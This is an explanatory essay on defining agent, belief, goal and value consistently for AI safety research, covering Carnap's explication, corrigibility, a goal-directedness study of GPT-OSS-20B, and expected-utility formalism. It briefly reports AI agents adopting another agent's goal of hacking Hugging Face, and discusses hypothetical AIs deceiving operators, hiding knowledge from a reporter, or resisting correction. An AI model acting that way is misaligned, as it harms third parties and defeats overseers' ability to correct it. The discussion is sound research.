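# Shared Ontologies for AI Safety: Defining Agents, Beliefs, Goals and Values Consistently

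## What a shared ontology is and why AI safety researchers want one

In AI safety research, a shared ontology is a set of linked definitions for words such as *agent*, *belief*, *goal* and *value*, which different researchers can use in the same sense. AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, and they can't state their main worries without these words. They worry that a system might pursue a goal nobody gave it, act on a false belief, or hold values that conflict with those of the people it works for. They borrowed the vocabulary from everyday speech, economics, biology and philosophy, where it never had a single meaning. *“Dirty concepts” in AI alignment discourses* uses *agency* as an example. Writers on AI risk sometimes mean the technical definition from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose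 actions that earn a numerical reward. At other times they have in mind what biologists say about organisms, or what philosophers and psychologists say about minds. As a remedy, the essay proposes mapping the definitions the field already uses.

### Three senses of "ontology"

The word *ontology* has the same problem. In philosophy, it means the study of what exists, including whether there are numbers or holes as well as tables and apples.

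In computer science, an ontology is a written specification of what the symbols in an information system mean, as the textbook chapter *Ontologies and Knowledge Sharing* defines it. It has a vocabulary of categories, an organisation of those categories (an apartment building is a kind of building) and a set of axioms that restrict how people may use the terms. For example, an axiom might rule out a building being in two distant places at once. Because apartment buildings are buildings, the axiom applies to them without being written again. The main purpose of an ontology is to help people who use different words for the same thing, such as "block of flats" and "condo", find the right symbol or learn that the ontology has none. The axioms also let software draw inferences and detect contradictions.

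AI researchers also use "ontology" to mean the concepts in which a particular agent represents its world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) uses the word this way. An agent with a classical picture of physics has atoms in its ontology, but an agent with a quantum picture may not, so a goal defined in terms of atoms may not refer to anything the second agent represents.

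A shared ontology for AI safety is an ontology in the computer scientist's sense, though most people who propose one write prose and mathematics for human readers. It need not settle what exists, but it needs a term for the concepts inside a machine, since safety researchers want to discuss them. It also shares a limit with other ontologies of this kind. Every chain of definitions ends in an undefined term, which users have to understand in the same way without help. For example, the textbook's formal definition of an apartment building relies on a property called "ownership", for which the computer has no definition.

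### The usual picture of an agent

Much of the work on these definitions comes from agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are, which grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argued roughly that most of the work of aligning a smarter-than-human system (giving it the aims its makers intend) could not yet begin because nobody had a working design for one, but that researchers could already study problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would face. Newer groups share this outlook. Dovetail, a research group discussed in *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, aims to understand the nature of AI agents through foundational mathematics.

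Researchers have not settled what kind of discipline this is. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) compared it with the classical models of science and mathematics and found that it fits neither. Scientists want theories that match observations, while mathematicians may choose axioms that describe nothing real. It seems that a definition of "agent" for safety purposes must be both exact enough to prove theorems about and close enough to real machines for the theorems to matter.

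The usual starting picture has three parts, which *Core of Mindness* sets out before questioning them. An agent has beliefs, normally in the form of probabilities. It has values, normally in the form of a utility function, which assigns a higher number to outcomes the agent prefers. And it has a decision theory, a rule that connects its choices with the outcomes it cares about. Picture a delivery drone with two possible landing spots. Its beliefs give the chance that each spot is the customer's yard. Its utility function ranks the possible results, with the yard high, a roof low and a busy road far below either. The simplest rule then picks the spot with the best average result, counting each result in proportion to its probability. (The formulas come later, with a rival version from neuroscience.)

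This picture is a working assumption, and *Core of Mindness* lists other starting points. One could think of an agent as something that acts on reasons, or as something that, like an organism, sustains itself and keeps its form as conditions change. One could also start from mind, meaning whatever thinks, understands and learns, and treat agency as secondary.

### Treating a machine as if it had beliefs

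Many readers will doubt that a drone has beliefs at all. The usual reply draws on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting what an object will do by assuming it is a rational agent. The predictor works out what the object ought to believe, given where it is and what it can perceive, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever furthers those wants in light of those beliefs. This works well against a strong chess program. An opponent can usefully forecast the program's moves by asking what a good player would do, but not by trying to trace the electric currents in the chip.

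Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which predicts from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts from what a thing is built to do. Which stance to use depends on which one works. The design stance is enough for a thermostat, and saying that it wants the room to be 20 degrees adds nothing to the prediction. For a dead bird, only the physical stance helps. Critics object that this test attributes beliefs too readily, since a hollow robot that merely acted like a person would count as having that person's beliefs. Stephen Stich objected that people often hold bizarre or irrational beliefs, which a method that assumes rationality can't accommodate. Several researchers have since tried to quantify Dennett's idea, and their measures belong with the definitions of an agent.

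In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) applied the stance to current systems. He grants that when someone uses a calculator or compiler, the goal belongs to that person. But when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. They got that goal from another AI agent, so it's hard to say which operator the goal belonged to.

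Levine uses a drone to show why the definitions matter for safety. Its goal determines whether it brings someone a pizza or a bomb. Even a drone that only wants to deliver pizzas can be dangerous, because if its map marks a stretch of highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic.

Now suppose an inspector has only seen the boxes land on the road. The drone may be trying to deliver pizzas with a bad map, or trying to block traffic with a good one. Both hypotheses fit the same flights, but they call for different repairs, because correcting the map would fix only the first problem. Whether the drone is safe therefore depends on both its goal and its beliefs, and the inspector can't check its safety without deciding what in the machine or its behaviour counts as a goal and what counts as a belief.

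### What "this model has a goal" can mean

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found something close to the drone thought experiment in a real system. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a text picture of a grid showing walls, the model's position and a goal square, and asked it to reach the goal one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and the model could always see the whole grid.

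One way to read "the model has a goal" is that the model behaves like something pursuing that goal. By that standard, GPT-OSS-20B did well on the smallest grids, where 97.3 per cent of its moves were the best available, but this fell to 78.7 per cent on the largest grids and 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so quirks of layout did not drive the result. But we cannot tell from the lower scores whether the model pursued the goal less firmly or was less able to find a route.

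Under an internal reading, researchers look for something inside the network that represents the target and guides the moves. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, known as probes, to decode from the model's internal activity what it took each square to contain. The resulting map marked walls poorly but put the model and the goal in roughly the right places. They then worked out the best move on this decoded map at every step. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. As in the pizza drone example, a good part of what looked like weak pursuit of the goal may be competent pursuit with a bad map.

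The map is an estimate, because the probes identified the contents of squares correctly only about 70 per cent of the time, and some of the matches may be luck. When the researchers altered activity in a single layer, at the kind of position where their probes had read it, the model's choices did not change. So although probes can read information about the squares from the model's activity, the experiment did not establish that the model uses that information to make its choices.

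On a third reading, a model's goal is whatever its training pushed it towards. Developers train language models first to predict text and then, for chat assistants, to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. On this reading, GPT-OSS-20B has no goal about squares as such. It heads for the square because the prompt asks it to, and other habits from training can interfere. Arghal and colleagues tested some grids with a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves on those grids went towards the key. They conjecture that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Levine points out a weakness in this reading, which is that a system that learned by maximising a reward often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially once it leaves the setting in which it learned.

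So the same model in the same small maze task gets three descriptions. It pursues the goal square less reliably as the maze gets harder, or it pursues the square fairly steadily but with a poor map of the maze, or it follows instructions but tends to go after keys. These descriptions can differ even if nobody has made an error.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such problems can't be solved. They imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for finding cheese, so the mouse's wandering is no evidence of whether it wants any. They also ask how fine-grained a goal is. Does a tennis player aim to win the match, or to win it within a certain number of minutes? Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger? They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates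 only how well some formal model fits the system. The examples seem to support a narrower claim. The question "does it have this goal?" has no answer until somebody has listed the candidate goals and the situations that would tell them apart, which is a reason to write the definitions down.

### What researchers ask of a shared ontology

The most immediate use of a shared ontology is to let researchers compare results. Two papers can both report on "goal-directedness" but measure different things. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, MacDermott and colleagues measure how well one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it optimises a given utility function, while Xu and Rivera train classifiers on a network's internal activity. Researchers can't infer anything about one measure from a high score on the other until someone works out how the two are related.

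A property also has to be defined before anyone can measure it or train a system to have it. In Levine's account, developers define the behaviour they want, measure it, train for it, test for it and only then deploy the system. An error in the definition carries through the later steps. For example, a company may want its content recommender to benefit users but leave "benefit" undefined and measure time on the platform instead. Content that makes people angry or addicted then scores well because it holds their attention. Developers who want a system that "does not pursue harmful goals" could likewise end up measuring the wrong thing if they leave that phrase undefined.

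The remaining task is to make disagreements visible. An early attempt, Arbital's *Linguistic conventions in value alignment*, part of an online reference work on the subject, separates five things that people run together when they talk about what an AI is for. Applied to the drone with the bad map, they come apart like this:

| What someone might mean by "the goal" | In the drone's case |
|---|---|
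| What the programmers said they wanted | The pizza at the address on the order |
| What they meant, and would rate highly if they saw the outcome | A hot pizza in the customer's hands and nobody hurt |
| What they ought to want | Perhaps fewer drones over a quiet street |
| What the system explicitly represents as preferred, if anything | Arrival at the point marked as the address on its map |
| What running the system tends to bring about | Pizzas on a highway |

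Arbital reserves *value* for what the programmers ought to want, and *utility* for the function of an agent that behaves roughly like an expected-utility maximiser, with no suggestion that high utility is good. *Goal* can mean any of the five, so two people who argue over "the AI's goal" may not be contradicting each other. The conventions keep the five distinct even if some turn out to coincide. This matters because some philosophers hold that what people ought to want is just what they would rate highly on seeing the outcome. If one word covered both, this claim would be a tautology, and opponents couldn't coherently deny it.

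### Dictionaries, frameworks and meta-theories

Proposals for a common vocabulary vary widely in ambition, and the most modest is a dictionary. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes a table of terms that defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks under uncertainty and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. According to a note, other authors use non-equivalent definitions, and the table fixes usage only for that document. Such a definition helps a reader follow the text, but the inspector can't use it to decide whether the drone has a goal, because it doesn't explain what a goal is.

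A formal framework defines its terms through one another. In Levine's, a world-model describes how states of the world produce observations and how actions change those states. A belief is a probability distribution over the same states. A utility function scores whole sequences of states, observations and actions, and a policy chooses the next action based on everything the agent has seen and done. The framework separates the drone's two failures. The mislabelled highway is a mismatch between the world-model and the world, and the bomb concerns the utility function. Unlike a dictionary definition, the framework also lets someone change the world-model or the utility function and work out which policy would then be best.

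A meta-theory studies what the frameworks have in common, where each applies and how to translate between them. The essay *We are confused about agency*, part of a series called "meta-theory of rationality", compares agency with biological life. Living things share evolution, inheritance through DNA and thermodynamic limits, but they work by many different mechanisms, some far harder to understand than others. If agency is like that, researchers should expect several theories that share common principles, each good for some kinds of agent or some aspects of agency, rather than a single elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. One critic replied in the comments that the flaws in the expected-utility picture are clues to a better theory that nobody has found yet.

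## How informal concepts are turned into linked definitions

To build a framework of linked definitions, researchers usually begin by collecting the words they want to define, with examples of how people use them. They choose one concept to start from and use it to define others. For each word, they write down what the definition has to do. A definition of "goal", for instance, must distinguish a drone that blocks traffic because it has a bad map from one that is trying to block traffic. Then they look for a mathematical definition that meets these requirements and test it on cases where they already know the answer. If a definition gives a wrong answer, they change it, and they usually have to change some of the definitions that depend on it too.

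### Explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's method for defining a single concept, which he called explication, is to replace an unclear and inexact concept (the explicandum) with a clearer and more exact one (the explicatum). The first step is to specify which use of the word is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, gives the example of the logician Alfred Tarski, who defined "true" as it applies to sentences. The "true" in "a true friend" would need its own explication. Someone who explicates "goal" for AI safety likewise has to specify whether they mean what a system represents as its target or what it tends to bring about.

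Carnap gave four criteria for a good explicatum, all of them matters of degree. It should be exact, which often means stating it in logical or mathematical terms. It should be similar enough to the old concept to serve the uses picked out at the start. It should be fruitful, so that people can state general laws with it or connect it to theories that already work. If several candidates meet these three criteria equally well, the simplest is best. The other criteria can outweigh similarity. For example, people used to call whales fish, but biologists reclassified them because a concept of fish that excluded whales was more useful for research.

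Carnap's own work on confirmation, the relation between a hypothesis and the evidence for it, shows what an explication can achieve. Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H before some evidence E comes in, and P(H | E) for its probability given that evidence. Carnap separated two things that scientists mean when they say that E confirms H:

- E confirms H *absolutely* if P(H | E) is above some fixed threshold.
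- E confirms H *incrementally* if P(H | E) is greater than P(H).

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the drone's map is wrong, and raises this to 40 per cent after a box lands on the highway. The landing confirms the hypothesis incrementally because it raises the probability by 30 percentage points, but it doesn't confirm it absolutely if the threshold for absolute confirmation is 50 per cent.

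Confusing incremental with absolute confirmation can lead to a paradox that Carl Hempel discovered, in which every statement confirms every other. Let E be the box on the highway and R the claim that it will rain in Lima tomorrow. E makes "E and R" more probable, because it establishes half of it. But "E and R" implies R. So if evidence for a claim is also evidence for whatever the claim implies, the box is evidence for rain in Lima. The argument fails once the two kinds of confirmation have separate definitions, because the step from E to "E and R" relies on incremental confirmation, while the step from "E and R" to R relies on absolute confirmation, which extends to a claim's consequences because they are always at least as probable as the claim.

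Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when stated precisely. That seems right for a question like whether it rains in Lima, which depends on what counts as rain. His reply is less reassuring in AI safety, where people worry, in ordinary words, that a machine might pursue something nobody wanted. If a formal definition of "goal" covers only some of the behavior they worry about, the behavior it leaves out is still dangerous.

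Carnap also held that no explicatum is the correct one. Several explications of the same word can coexist for different purposes, and anyone comparing them must use a language that belongs to none of them.

### Why one question leads to others

Carnap worked on one concept at a time, whereas *A hermeneutic net for agency* (tsvibt, 2023) proposes working on many at once. The essay claims that people don't yet have the concepts they need to design an AI that does what humans want. They have to find better ones, but they can only describe what they are looking for using the concepts they already have.

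A corrigible agent is, roughly, one that lets people correct it. A good definition of "corrigible" should make it true that such an agent doesn't optimise to deceive its operators, so researchers can use that statement to test a definition. To apply the test, they need to know what "optimise", "deceive" and "operator" mean. If they define optimisation as controlling the world so that it ends up in a small set of possible worlds, then defining "corrigible" also requires them to say what the "world" includes. An operator might check the system by looking at its internals, and the system could deceive that operator through the way it thinks, so its thinking has to count as part of the world.

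According to the essay, this "infectious questioning" is likely to end in gridlock, with so many concepts in doubt that none can be used to clarify the others.

People often avoid the gridlock by calling a case that doesn't fit their concepts weird and moving on, or by stretching a concept just far enough to cover it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player and an exact copy each choose whether to cooperate. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet cooperation is irrational under the standard theory of rational choice. One can dismiss this as an oddity or suspect that the theory is wrong. tsvibt speculates that a suspicion of this kind led to timeless decision theory, under which cooperating with the copy is rational.

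A better set of concepts might also require several changes, each of which would make things worse on its own. Researchers who revise one word at a time would then keep undoing their changes.

### The hermeneutic net

The proposed remedy is to analyse all the relevant concepts at once. This resembles the "hermeneutic circle" in hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, where a newly understood passage changes how readers see its context, and the context then changes how they read the passage. The essay lists about a hundred words to analyse this way, including *agency*, *belief*, *goal*, *flaw*, *self* and *possible*.

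Each word first gets a preliminary analysis. This doesn't try to settle what the word means. It gathers material that will help someone who is working on a neighbouring word. For "goal", the collection might look like this:

- Examples and clear non-examples, with borderline cases. A chess program is an example and a dead bird is not. The mouse in a maze without cheese is a case where it's unclear whether the question makes sense.
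- The intuitions at the centre of the word, and examples that pull them apart. What a system represents as its target and what it brings about are two such intuitions, and the drone with the bad map separates them.
- Formal concepts that capture part of the word, such as a utility function, with a note of what each leaves out.
- Sentences that use the word and ought to be true, such as "a system with a harmless goal can still do harm", along with any contradictions between them.
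- Reasons for thinking that one could, or couldn't, do without the word. The essay added this after Mateusz Bagiński pointed out that analysing a concept may bias people towards keeping it.

Suppose researchers have prepared "action" in this way and then turn to "decision", and one of them proposes that a decision is what happens when an agent selects an action. They can check this against the examples of actions they have already collected, including the doubtful ones, without having to investigate action again. When they change a concept or invent a new one, they rewrite the old examples and sentences with it and look for new problems. They can also revise two concepts together, asking which versions of "action" and "decision" make the most sense of the sentence linking them.

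The essay presents all this as an untested idea, the first obvious thing to try, and lists reasons it might fail. Researchers may have no good way to tell promising new concepts from bad ones, in which case their suggestions will repeat the same mistakes. A future agent may change itself, which would make any description of it provisional. People also fill gaps in their understanding of other minds by assuming those minds work like their own. Someone who imagines being a bat will probably picture the bat's surroundings in three dimensions. This may be correct, but they are relying on their own sense of space and may not notice. Similarly, someone might ask what an unfamiliar agent wants without ever asking whether its wanting works like a human's.

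### Keeping, formalising or dropping a concept

Researchers can't stop work until the net is finished, so they need a way to handle inadequate concepts in the meantime. The essay describes three responses and illustrates them with a proposal to make AI safe by making it honest. People could ask an honest AI what its plans would lead to, and reject any plan with results they don't like.

They could keep using "honest" without defining it. The word would still cover everything that made the plan attractive, but it would be too vague to guide what to build, and people might use it in different senses without noticing.

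Developers could formalise part of honesty, which would give them a definite problem to work on. For example, they could train a separate "reporter" system to read facts out of the AI's internals, such as where the AI believes the cheese is in a maze. They can check the reporter's answers about cheese, but not its answers about ideas that are new to humanity. An honest person speaks from the same point of view from which they plan, so their reports should cover whatever is guiding their actions. But the reporter is a separate system, so its reports may leave out some of what guides the AI's actions. If developers delete everything the reporter identifies as knowledge about manipulating people, they may push the AI into holding that knowledge in a form the reporter doesn't recognise.

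Researchers could also drop the concept, but they would lose any plan that depended on it. This doesn't matter for "anger", since no promising plan for AI safety relied on preventing AI from getting angry. "Wanting" is harder to give up. If an AI is useful because it chooses actions for their consequences, something must determine which consequences it aims at, and researchers need a word for that. If they ban "goal", they will probably bring it back under another name and with less care. The substitute may then be a "dirty concept", a word that seems unproblematic but keeps the old confusion.

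The essay seems too critical of partial formalisation, though. Carnap's two partial definitions of confirmation were useful because each came with a clear statement of what it covered. The reporter is a reasonable research project as long as its designers don't call it honesty.

### An example: corrigibility

The essay's main example is the "hard problem of corrigibility", which is to build an agent that reasons as if from its programmers' point of view. The programmers see the agent as incomplete and possibly faulty, and it should see itself the same way. If its calculations recommend something drastic, it should suspect the calculations and ask the programmers.

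Suppose the drone works out that the best place to land is the middle of the highway. A plain expected-utility maximiser would land there. A corrigible drone would treat such a strange result as evidence of a mistake in its map or in how its designers taught it to score outcomes, and would contact them before landing. This description is easy to understand, but it uses several words that nobody has defined.

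One is *flaw*. If the drone judges good and bad only by its utility function, an error in the map is a flaw because it lowers the score the drone can expect to achieve. An error in the utility function isn't a flaw by that standard, because the score is calculated with that same function. So this formal concept covers correcting beliefs but not correcting goals. As tsvibt observes, a utility function captures only some of what people mean by corrigibility, and the other technical proposals capture different parts.

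*Trying* is also hard to define. A drone that is trying to get its errors fixed might give the same answers in an inspection as one that is trying to appear error-free. Telling them apart requires an account of what a system is trying to do that doesn't depend only on its answers.

Definitions of corrigibility also depend on the concept of *self*. The essay mentions two ways to define a corrigible agent. In the first, the agent believes that it is flawed and that its methods for finding its own flaws are flawed too. In the second, it treats the human as inside the boundary of its own agency, so it accepts the human's corrections as self-corrections. The two definitions can lead to different behavior. A drone that thought itself faulty but thought its owner even worse would fit the first definition, and might still resist being changed. A drone that regarded its owner as part of itself might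 accept corrections gladly, but it might also overrule the owner, as a person overrules a passing impulse. Choosing between the definitions, or combining them, requires knowing more about where an agent ends and which of its parts have authority over which.

One commenter objected that many of the listed words, such as *probability*, *cause* and *information*, belong to established sciences and don't need new definitions from philosophers. The commenter thought it would be better to connect the confusing concepts to those sciences. A theory of agency, for instance, should fit with existing theories of causation and learning. Researchers could then build agents that follow rival theories and test them in simulated worlds like Minecraft. The commenter admitted that the established theories might be faulty, but thought that questioning them was not a promising way to make progress.

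The objection would make the list much shorter. But it doesn't affect the corrigibility example much, because none of those sciences has settled what *flaw*, *trying* and *self* mean. The objection also assumes that physics, information theory and the rest should serve as the foundation, while the essay denies that concepts become more basic in any single direction.

### Choosing the basic concept

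Anyone writing a framework still has to choose a starting point. *A phylogeny of agents* imagines several scientists looking at an ant colony. An economist sees a market, a biologist sees a living organism and a cognitive scientist sees a system that processes information. Each has good evidence, since the economic models predict the ants' foraging patterns, the biological account explains how the colony adapts and the cognitive one explains how it solves hard optimisation problems. The scientists agree about what the ants do, but each would build a definition of "agent" around a different idea.

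*Ground of Agency/Mindness* collects starting points of this kind. The usual three-part picture comes from the intuition that an agent robustly wants something, in the sense that it effectively tries to get a lot of it. The page then asks where one would end up by starting from a different intuition. Here are its candidates, with the delivery drone as a test case:

| Starting idea | An agent or mind is something that... | Does the drone count? |
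|---|---|---|
| Wanting | effectively tries to get a lot of something | Yes, if it keeps finding ways to the yard when its usual route is blocked |
| Following reasons | behaves according to some logic or reasons | Only if its computations amount to reasons |
| Self-maintenance | keeps its own form while adapting to change | Hardly, if other people charge and repair it |
| Thinking | can think, understand and learn | It depends on definitions of all three |
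| Internal sharing | connects its parts with one another, to a large extent, where that would be useful | Partly, if what its camera detects reaches the part that plans the route |

The concept a framework starts from affects how it defines other terms as well as "agent". A framework that starts from wanting defines belief as whatever connects wants to actions. One that starts from self-maintenance would probably define a goal by its contribution to keeping the system going. Under this second framework, a drone that carried a bomb and did nothing to preserve itself would be a poor example of an agent, although safety researchers worry about such drones. They could still use the framework to study living things, but they would need another word for the drone.

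The usual starting point also has the mathematical advantage that its formulas follow from more modest assumptions about preferences, but this doesn't show that wanting is the right basic concept. *Ground of Agency/Mindness* also asks whether agents and minds might belong to some more basic category, such as adaptive systems, in which case researchers should define that category first.

### Starting from intuitions or from the danger

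Researchers also have to decide what a definition is for, and they have disagreed about this for goal-directedness. In the *forward* approach, they turn intuitions about what it is to pursue a goal into a definition, test it against philosophical intuitions, and then ask whether the arguments for AI risk apply to systems that fit it. In the *backward* approach, they start with the arguments for AI risk and look for the property those arguments depend on.

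The objection to the backward approach is that it leads back to the intuitive ideas the forward approach was trying to define. Stephen Omohundro, for example, argued that goal-directed AI systems would tend to improve themselves and become more rational, whatever their goals. His argument assumes that such systems do things that clearly help them reach their goals, which is just the ordinary idea of pursuing a goal. So reading the risk arguments more closely won't provide a definition.

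One critic doubted that the two approaches are distinct, because working forward requires choosing which intuitions to start from. Intuitions about human goals probably leave out a lot that matters, while using intuitions about superintelligent machines is close to starting from the danger. The critic also doubted that agency has a fundamental property to find. Tables and democracy have no formal definition, and we shouldn't expect one for agency either. It may be better to treat agency as a loose cluster of traits and ask which ones dangerous agents would share, such as making long-term plans. Researchers could then design training to prevent the traits that add a lot to the danger but little to the system's abilities.

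The reply dropped the sharp distinction between forward and backward but kept the search for a core idea. On this view, people can adapt a basic concept of goal-directedness, close to the human one, to different uses. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has worked this way on causation and knowledge. He takes a core idea, tests it against philosophers' puzzles, and then adapts it to a particular problem, even if the result looks odd in ordinary language. The reply also noted that nobody yet understands the dangerous traits well enough to train against them.

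Another worry was that researchers might reject a definition because it conflicts with their intuitions, even though it would have worked well in the risk arguments. The defence was that intuitions are a guide and researchers can give some of them up. With that reply, the two sides aren't far apart. In Carnap's terms, the forward approach puts similarity first and the backward approach puts fruitfulness first. The whale example suggests that fruitfulness should take priority when they conflict. But biologists could try out the new concept of fish in a science of animals. Safety researchers have no comparable science of agents, so they have more reason to keep their intuitions for now.

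### Finding the mathematics and testing it

Mathematicians have sometimes turned an intuition into a definition that nearly everyone accepted. Alex Altair gives two examples in a dialogue with Elizabeth. One is the "effective method", a calculation that a person could actually carry out. Early in the twentieth century, mathematicians agreed that some calculations were effective methods but couldn't say exactly what that meant, so they proposed various definitions. Then Alan Turing described a simple machine that models someone following an algorithm, and his colleagues found it convincing. Within a few years they had proved that each of the other proposals either was equivalent to Turing's or covered only part of it.

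Claude Shannon's definition of information succeeded for other reasons. He derived it from axioms that seemed intuitively right, and then proved theorems that were clearly useful for building communication systems. It also fits some advice from turntrout, an alignment researcher, who recommends building new mathematics out of existing pieces that match the parts of the concept. One piece is surprisal, log₂(1/p), which is higher for less probable outcomes. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The other piece is the ordinary average, weighted by probability. Put together, they give expected surprisal, which is Shannon's measure:

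H = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, because the result is rarely surprising.

Altair thinks a definition of "agent" will win acceptance in the same way, when someone publishes a framework and readers recognise that it gets the idea right. Elizabeth asked whether agent foundations had reduced anyone's confusion yet, and Altair said no. The *Deconfusion* page on the wiki of Altair's research group, Dovetail, says that researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable but haven't managed to define them. Researchers also have nothing like the agreement that Turing won, and Altair writes in *About this wiki* that very few statements about the field would be acceptable to most of them without changes.

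Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes a method for formalizing concepts. Altair tries to become less confused about a concept, explains it to other people to expose the gaps, and looks for a formal definition. The next steps are to check the definition against examples and to prove theorems with it. The examples include a ball rolling down a hill, a bottle cap, an ideal gas at thermal equilibrium, biological evolution, humans and the entire universe.

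We can try this on Altair's informal account of optimisation, in which something steers a system's state into a smaller region of its possible states. Evolution and humans seem to fit, but so does the ball, which ends up at the bottom of the hill from many starting points. Even the bottle cap might qualify, because it keeps the water in a small region instead of letting it spill anywhere. Researchers can either narrow the definition of optimisation until it excludes the ball and the cap, or leave it broad and put the difference between a ball and a drone into the definition of an agent. Altair's provisional picture of an agent adds a world-model and a boundary with inputs and outputs. Altair also hopes to prove that any process that optimises successfully in a wide range of worlds must be something like an agent, since it would have to work out which world it was in. Such a proof would make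 the two definitions support each other.

Readers have asked how anyone would know whether this work was making progress. One warned against demanding quick results, because Einstein noticed something strange about light at sixteen and took about ten years to produce a theory. Altair wrote in *Agent foundations* that it was hard to see how experiments would be relevant. A commenter replied that humans and current AI models are both available to study, and that the models take few resources to test. The same commenter thought computation was a misleading precedent, since it may be unusually easy to formalise and people have failed to find neat definitions for many other intuitive ideas. Other commenters pointed out that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics. If so, his work is weak evidence that researchers can set out to define a concept for a practical purpose and succeed.

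Altair replied that researchers constantly worry about whether their assumptions match reality, but that no theory yet made claims strong enough to test. That is a fair answer about experiments designed to confirm a theory, but it doesn't explain why real systems shouldn't serve as examples in the meantime, alongside the ball and the bottle cap. In 2025 Altair could say that existing AI models didn't display the phenomenon in question. That is harder to maintain since the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. A definition of "agent" or "goal" should help us understand that case.

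## Expected utility and active inference as common formal languages

Researchers who want exact definitions of *belief* and *goal* can start from two existing sets. Economists describe an agent as maximising expected utility. Some neuroscientists describe it as predicting what it will observe and then acting to make the prediction come true, which they call active inference. Levine writes both in the same notation, so we can check term by term where they agree.

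### The decision process

Both frameworks describe an agent that acts step by step in a world it can't fully see, a set-up called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At step t the world is in a hidden state zₜ. The agent receives an observation xₜ, which depends on the state but may be noisy or incomplete, and chooses an action aₜ. The world then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and chance. Levine's version has finitely many states, observations and actions, and ends after N steps.

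| Symbol | Meaning | In the delivery drone's case |
|---|---|---|
| zₜ | Hidden state | Whether the drone is above the yard or the highway |
| xₜ | Observation | Green or grey ground in the camera |
| aₜ | Action | Descend, climb or move on |
| p(x \| z), T(z′ \| z, a) | World-model: how states produce observations, and how actions change states | How often yards look green, and where the drone ends up after each move |
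| hₜ | History | Every picture and every move so far |
| π(a \| h) | Policy | The rule that picks the next move from the history |
| qₜ(z) | Belief | 80 per cent yard, 20 per cent highway |
| τ | Trajectory: everything that happens, hidden states included | The whole flight, including where the drone really was |

The world-model also gives a probability p(z₁) for each starting state. Once someone has chosen a policy, every possible trajectory has a probability:

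Q(τ | π) = p(z₁) · Π p(xₜ | zₜ) π(aₜ | hₜ) · Π T(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

The formula multiplies the probabilities of the starting state, all the observations and actions, and all the moves from one state to the next. It describes what the agent expects to happen if it follows the policy. The world may behave differently, as it does for the drone whose map marks a highway as the delivery address.

As the agent acts, its belief changes but its world-model stays the same. Levine concedes that this is unrealistic, since real agents also revise their world-models. But the agent can still learn about how the world works if its designer includes the unknown facts in the hidden state.

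The agent updates its belief in two stages. First it uses T to predict where its last action has probably taken it, and then it revises that prediction using its new observation. Suppose the drone's predicted belief is 80 per cent yard and 20 per cent highway, and its camera then reports grey ground. According to the drone's world-model, the camera reports grey 10 per cent of the time above a yard and 90 per cent of the time above a highway. Bayes's rule multiplies each predicted probability by the probability of the report, giving 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the yard and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for the highway. The sum, 0.26, is the probability the drone gave to a grey report before receiving one. Dividing each product by 0.26 gives a new belief of 31 per cent yard and 69 per cent highway.

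### Choosing by expected utility

In the economists' framework, the agent has a utility function u(τ) over trajectories and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of u(τ) under Q(τ | π).

Why should anyone expect an agent to choose this way? The classic answer is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four axioms:

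- *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- *Continuity.* Small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse its preferences. If it ranks the yard above a roof and the roof above a road, some gamble between the yard and the road is exactly as good as the roof.
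- *Independence.* Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one it prefers. If the drone prefers the yard to the roof, it also prefers an even chance of yard or road to an even chance of roof or road.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function u such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when

Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω)

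where ω runs over the outcomes. Continuity shows where the numbers come from. Let the yard have utility 1 and the road 0. If the drone is indifferent between the roof and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the yard and a 70 per cent chance of the road, the roof has utility 0.3. The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, describes the same preferences.

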